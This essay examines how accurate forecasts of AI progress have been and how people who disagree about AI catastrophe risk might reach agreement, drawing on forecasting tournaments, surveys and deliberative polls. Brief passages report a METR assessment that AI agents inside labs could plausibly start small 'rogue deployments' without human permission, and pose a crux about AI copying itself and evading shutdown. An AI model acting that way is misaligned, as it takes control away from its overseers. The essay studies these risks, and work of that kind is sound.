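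One surprise is evidence about which forecasters to trust next, though it doesn't prove that any of them was foolish, because things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. The proof was five times as likely on a 50% forecast as on a 10% one, so someone who had considered both groups equally reliable about AI and mathematics should now favour those who gave the higher chance by five to one. This leaves aside experts who were cautious only because of the prize rules.

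AI also improved at programming faster than experts predicted. In November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the report that the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and the previous leaders one each. A few lucky answers would change such a score a lot, but they would hardly explain a five-year error. By early May, METR's measure of software tasks had also almost reached the panel's forecast for the end of 2026.

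These examples exaggerate the error, however, because a forecast for 2030 can prove too low as early as 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030. Even if half of all forecasts were too high and half too low, every forecast proved wrong before its target date would be an underestimate. A fair check includes only forecasts whose target date has passed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in several fields, and 38 of its near-term questions had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The tendency to underestimate AI's test scores is therefore probably real, and specialists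 and superforecasters share it.

Forecasters have repeatedly had to raise their predictions of AI test scores. This suggests that each revision was too small, because people who use evidence well should not keep being surprised in the same direction.

Their revision of AI's expected impact by 2040 was not necessarily too small as well. A model can do very well on a test long before hospitals, courts and factories reorganise their work around it, so a forecaster who learned that AI was progressing faster than expected in mathematics might reasonably have changed their view of its effect on society much less. LEAP's second survey also took place half a year before the Riemann proof. A third would show whether forecasters treated the proof as evidence about AI in general or only about AI in mathematics.

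Governments can also act sooner than forecasters expect, and whether a forecast was right can then depend on its exact wording. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

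### Did beliefs about risk change too?

AI researchers have brought forward their forecasts of AI's capability, but their median estimate of the risk has not risen. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, cited by Field, the median date for AI exceeding human performance was 2061. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047. The median probability they gave to an outcome such as human extinction was 5% in the group's first survey, cited by Hoes and Gilardi, and still 5% in 2023.

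The surveys reached different researchers, and many people choose 5% because it is a round number for "unlikely but possible". The risk question also had no deadline, so expecting machines that surpass humans 14 years sooner gives people a reason to raise their estimate of the total risk only if they think an earlier arrival is more dangerous, for instance because society needs those years to prepare.

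A large change in someone's beliefs about AI capability may change their beliefs about risk only a little. LEAP's median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If new results persuade someone who shares that view to double their probability of rapid progress, from 20% to 40%, their estimate of the risk rises only from 3.6% to 5.2%, a difference they might not report if they answer in round numbers.

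Coming to expect faster progress should also make people more hopeful. LEAP asked about the benefits of AI in June and July 2026, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's forecast of American life expectancy in 2100 as 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Experts also expected 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. A person could therefore become more afraid and more hopeful at once, and their answer to a question that weighs concern against excitement might not change. This is unlikely to explain why American concern has stayed level, because the share of people who feel equally concerned and excited should then have grown, but it fell slightly between 2024 and 2026.

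People's views of AI's risks can also change when their views of its capabilities don't. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read about AI's dangers came to think worse of its effect on society, but they didn't expect it to be a better doctor or teacher than they had before. The Harvard audience also raised its estimates of the risk after a discussion of arguments, with no new AI system to react to. Test scores and proofs mainly show what AI can do, while much of the dispute about danger concerns what a very capable AI would do and whether anyone could stop it. If LEAP asks the same people again for their catastrophe forecasts under slow and rapid progress, it can distinguish those who changed their minds about how fast AI will progress from those who changed their minds about how dangerous fast progress would be.

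## What helps people who disagree about AI reach agreement?

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can often agree on what to do about it. Debate has done much less to narrow the gap between their estimates of the danger, even when they argued for months, could win money for persuading one another, and understood the other side's case.

Agreement can mean several things. Two people agree on the *facts* if they both accept, say, that an AI system helped prove a famous theorem. They agree on *probabilities* if they give similar odds that AI will cause a disaster. They agree on *policy* if they want the same action from a government or company, whatever their reasons.

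### The same policy at different odds

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute offered 169 participants money for changing one another's minds about threats to humanity. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. But when asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts against different threats, both groups gave AI the largest share.

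They may have thought that AI risk was getting too little money at the time. For another question, they had to imagine that nobody was spending anything on such threats and divide $50 billion. After the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to preventing nuclear disaster and put AI second.

A cheap precaution can make sense to people whose estimates differ enormously. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% expects it to save

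0.0012 × 0.1 × 8 billion ≈ 1 million lives

and someone who puts the risk at 20% expects it to save 160 million. If the measure costs $1 billion, the first person sees a price of about $1,000 a life and the second about $6, so both should want it. If it costs $20 trillion, the prices are about $20 million and $125,000. American regulators commonly accept costs of around $10 million to save a life, so by that standard only the more worried person would pay. (Counting future generations would make both more willing.)

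People with different estimates should therefore find it easier to agree on testing AI models than on halting their development. American opinion broadly fits this pattern. Democrats and Republicans both want humans to keep control of AI, but they disagree about falling behind other countries.

People who agree on forecasts may still disagree on policy. Economists and the public, for example, make fairly similar economic forecasts but disagree about a job guarantee.

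### Four months of argument

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. These were the two groups' final medians for AI:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
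| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of discussion barely changed the gap between the two sides. Neither side "materially moved the other's views", according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. When participants in a survey after the tournament assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

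The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree about a probability. If one learns that the other's estimate is 12%, that number is evidence that the other has seen something important, and each should keep revising until their estimates match. But real people seldom start from the same assumptions, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* raises this as an objection to applying the theorem to practical disputes.

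The tournament's organisers suggest another explanation, that people look for evidence to confirm their views when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. These findings support the explanation only weakly, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to come late would also make extreme forecasts only for later dates, and anyone whose colleagues are all worried could overestimate how common worry is.

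The format may also have made agreement harder. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant blamed strong team identities for "tribal stubbornness". Another would have preferred calls to comment threads, and a third barely got to know their teammates, who were mostly anonymous usernames. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, while only 9% of the superforecasters had.

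### Who turned out to be right?

On the 38 questions (out of 172) that had answers by mid-2025, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But this near-tie hides two opposite errors:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2035 | 2030 | 2025 |
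| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters in all three rows, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. (The experts in each row come from different fields.) Across the olympiad and three standard AI tests, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Experts have therefore been more accurate on AI so far, but four questions about test scores and competitions are weak evidence for trusting anyone's view of extinction.

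Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with how high they put the risks for 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The check therefore did not show whose long-run view to trust, either. Individual participants were also no more accurate than a formula that continued current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts can improve accuracy even if nobody changes their mind.

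### Looking for the questions that divide people

The institute's next attempt was smaller and more intensive. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

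This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimate of the risk. The researchers and participants collected about 250 ideas, and everyone then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four.

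By the end of the debate, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention governments were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

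A good crux is a question that could plausibly be answered either way and whose answer would change people's estimates of the risk. The table lists some of the questions, each group's median probability of a "yes" by 2030, and its median estimate of the catastrophe risk if the answer is yes and if it is no.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Chance of yes: worried / sceptics | Worried group's risk: yes / no | Sceptics' risk: yes / no |
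|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to controlling advanced AI | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
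| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about evaluators was among the best for bringing the sides together, but on average its answer would close only about 5% of the gap. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1%.

Simple arithmetic limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. A person's estimate today must equal the average of their possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who now says 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later saying 1%, because

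0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.1%

A sceptic who expects to remain a sceptic is therefore being consistent and isn't necessarily closed-minded.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would not change their views at all if leading safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants took a change in their peers' views as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, rather than simply copying their peers. Either way, the groups disagree about whom to trust.

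The two sides also began with different assumptions about what happens by default. Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive. An invented example shows how much this can affect the estimated risk. If extinction takes five steps, each with a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival takes three successes, each with a 93% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. The individual probabilities all seem moderate, yet the totals are close to the two groups' actual medians.

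The cruxes may be unreliable, because people are poor judges of what would change their minds. Worried participants mostly didn't expect new policies to affect their estimates much, but several later changed their estimates because of policy. The group's forecast of the risk if AI caused two increasingly deadly disasters by 2030 was also 37% when they had ten minutes to think and 17% when they had an hour.

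Small changes of mind are normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars from various disputes. About 34% of them described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### What has happened to those questions since?

Most of the 2023 questions stay open until 2030, and progress in AI isn't always relevant to what the two sides disagree about. One question was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems. The worried group gave this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. AI's gold-medal result at the olympiad doesn't settle it, because the people who set olympiad problems already know the solutions. But neither side expected the answer to change their risk estimates much. If the answer is yes, the median sceptic's estimate would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the worried group's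 would be slightly lower than if the answer is no.

The 2023 question about evaluators has moved closer to a "yes". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The evaluators concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them highly robust against security measures, and they expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. A "yes" requires more, including the ability to evade shutdown outside the laboratory. Still, the median sceptic had given only a 1% chance of a "yes" by the end of 2030, which now looks too low.

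Nobody has shown whether these sceptics became more worried as a result. Asking the same 22 people again would test whether they follow the rules they set for themselves.

### Expert consensus and trusted messengers

Telling people that experts agree should help most when they wrongly believe that experts are divided. The best-known research on this is about climate change. In a 2024 study, the psychologist Bojana Većkalov and her colleagues told people in 27 countries that climate scientists almost unanimously agree that humans are warming the planet. People's estimates of that agreement rose, and their belief in climate change and worry about it rose slightly, but their support for public action did not.

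AI is a harder case because experts are divided about the odds of disaster, so an honest statement of consensus has to be about something other than those odds. The one-sentence statement that AI leaders signed in May 2023 called extinction risk a global priority but gave no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Support for it varies a lot between audiences. In 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared with 93% of the people who came to hear a talk on the subject there in 2026.

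The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, records disagreement rather than seeking consensus. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries and several international bodies. It summarises evidence and recommends no policies. On the chance of losing control of AI within several years, it reports that some experts find this implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the outcome would be so serious. This approach makes the report acceptable to governments that want different policies, but nobody can later score its accuracy, because words such as "modest" can fit almost any outcome.

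Who delivers a message may matter as much as what it says, though the evidence for this comes from vaccines, not AI. In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, misinformation made Democrats and Republicans see a new vaccine as more harmful, by similar amounts. Corrections from party leaders partly reversed this effect, but only when the leaders belonged to the reader's own party. The study compared party leaders with each other, so a doctor or an unnamed source might have persuaded both sides.

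Other research suggests that evidence matters more. In earlier experiments, conversations with an AI chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, perhaps because they saw the chatbot as neutral. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. The chatbot responded to each person's own reasons, which a general announcement can't do. But conspiracy theories are usually about past events, so evidence can count against them more directly than against a forecast for 2100.

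### Ordinary citizens with time to think

Most surveys about AI policy don't present the arguments first, but the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before asking what they think. In 2026 it asked over 40,000 Americans about policies that supporters of both parties had backed after such briefings. The program's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that majorities of Democrats and Republicans nationally agreed on 106 policies across 14 topics, including AI. Most of the AI policies had majority support from both parties in every competitive state and district surveyed.

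That shows agreement exists but is weak evidence of how common it is, because the researchers chose policies that had already won support from both parties. The samples also came from opt-in panels. And without a comparison group that skipped the briefings, nobody can tell whether the briefings created the agreement or participants already agreed.

A *deliberative poll* questions a cross-section of people before and after they read balanced material, talk in small groups and put questions to experts. Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on AI chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted chatbots that use a person's past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it. People may find it much harder to agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe than on how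 a product should behave. A company that sells AI also has an interest in which questions such a forum discusses.

### When agreement is a mistake

Agreement is of little use if everyone is wrong. Superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by the time it did, and experts had given it 8.6%. A committee drawn from both groups could have confidently agreed that this was very unlikely. People could see the mistake because the forecasting tournament had recorded exact forecasts with a deadline.

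Interested parties can also shape a consensus. METR's 2026 assessment depended on the companies it assessed. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing or removed confidential information about itself. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR published these limitations itself, so readers can take them into account.

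Recording disagreement and setting deadlines for forecasts are useful protections, but they work poorly for the distant future. For questions beyond 2030, the tournament rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, since nobody could check the outcome in time. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. Better judges may be less worried, but these scores may not measure judgment. Superforecasters scored best on such questions mainly by predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better. A prize for guessing the majority view could also discourage people from departing from it.

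A single probability can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that certainly has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. Someone who counts only the certain star puts the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 6, while someone who counts every possible star puts it at 4 in 6. They know the same things but seem to disagree by 50 percentage points. If each gave both numbers, they would agree. Some of the disagreement about AI risk may arise this way, but probably not most of it, because the sceptics and worried participants of 2023 explained their reasons at length and still differed.

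### Matching the remedy to the cause

People who disagree because they lack information should change their views when they get it. Newcomers at the Harvard talk changed theirs far more than people who already knew the subject. Asking each side to state the other's best arguments is a quick way to check whether information is what they lack. If both sides can do it, as they could in 2023, another briefing is unlikely to help.

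If the disagreement comes from **distrust of sources**, the two sides can choose a judge together before the evidence arrives. The 2023 question about a solution to controlling AI let the worried team choose the judges, which helps explain why a "yes" would not have changed the median sceptic's view.

If **group loyalty** leads people to change their answers when a party's name appears, leaders of both parties could present the same information together, or researchers could present it before either party has taken a side. The vaccine experiment makes joint presentation promising, but researchers would have to test whether it works for AI.

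Evidence can't settle a difference in **values**. Two people may agree on every forecast and still disagree about how much safety to give up for faster medical progress. They can only bargain, compromise or vote.

People who understand each other but still give different odds can agree on what to do if certain evidence appears. Suppose a law would impose safety measures costing $1 trillion, but only if evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic in 2023 gave that finding a 1% chance, so would have expected the law to cost $10 billion. The median worried participant gave it a 25% chance and would have expected to get the protection in the cases that mattered most. Both could have supported the law without settling their disagreement, provided they trusted the evaluators and the companies could not withdraw from the tests.
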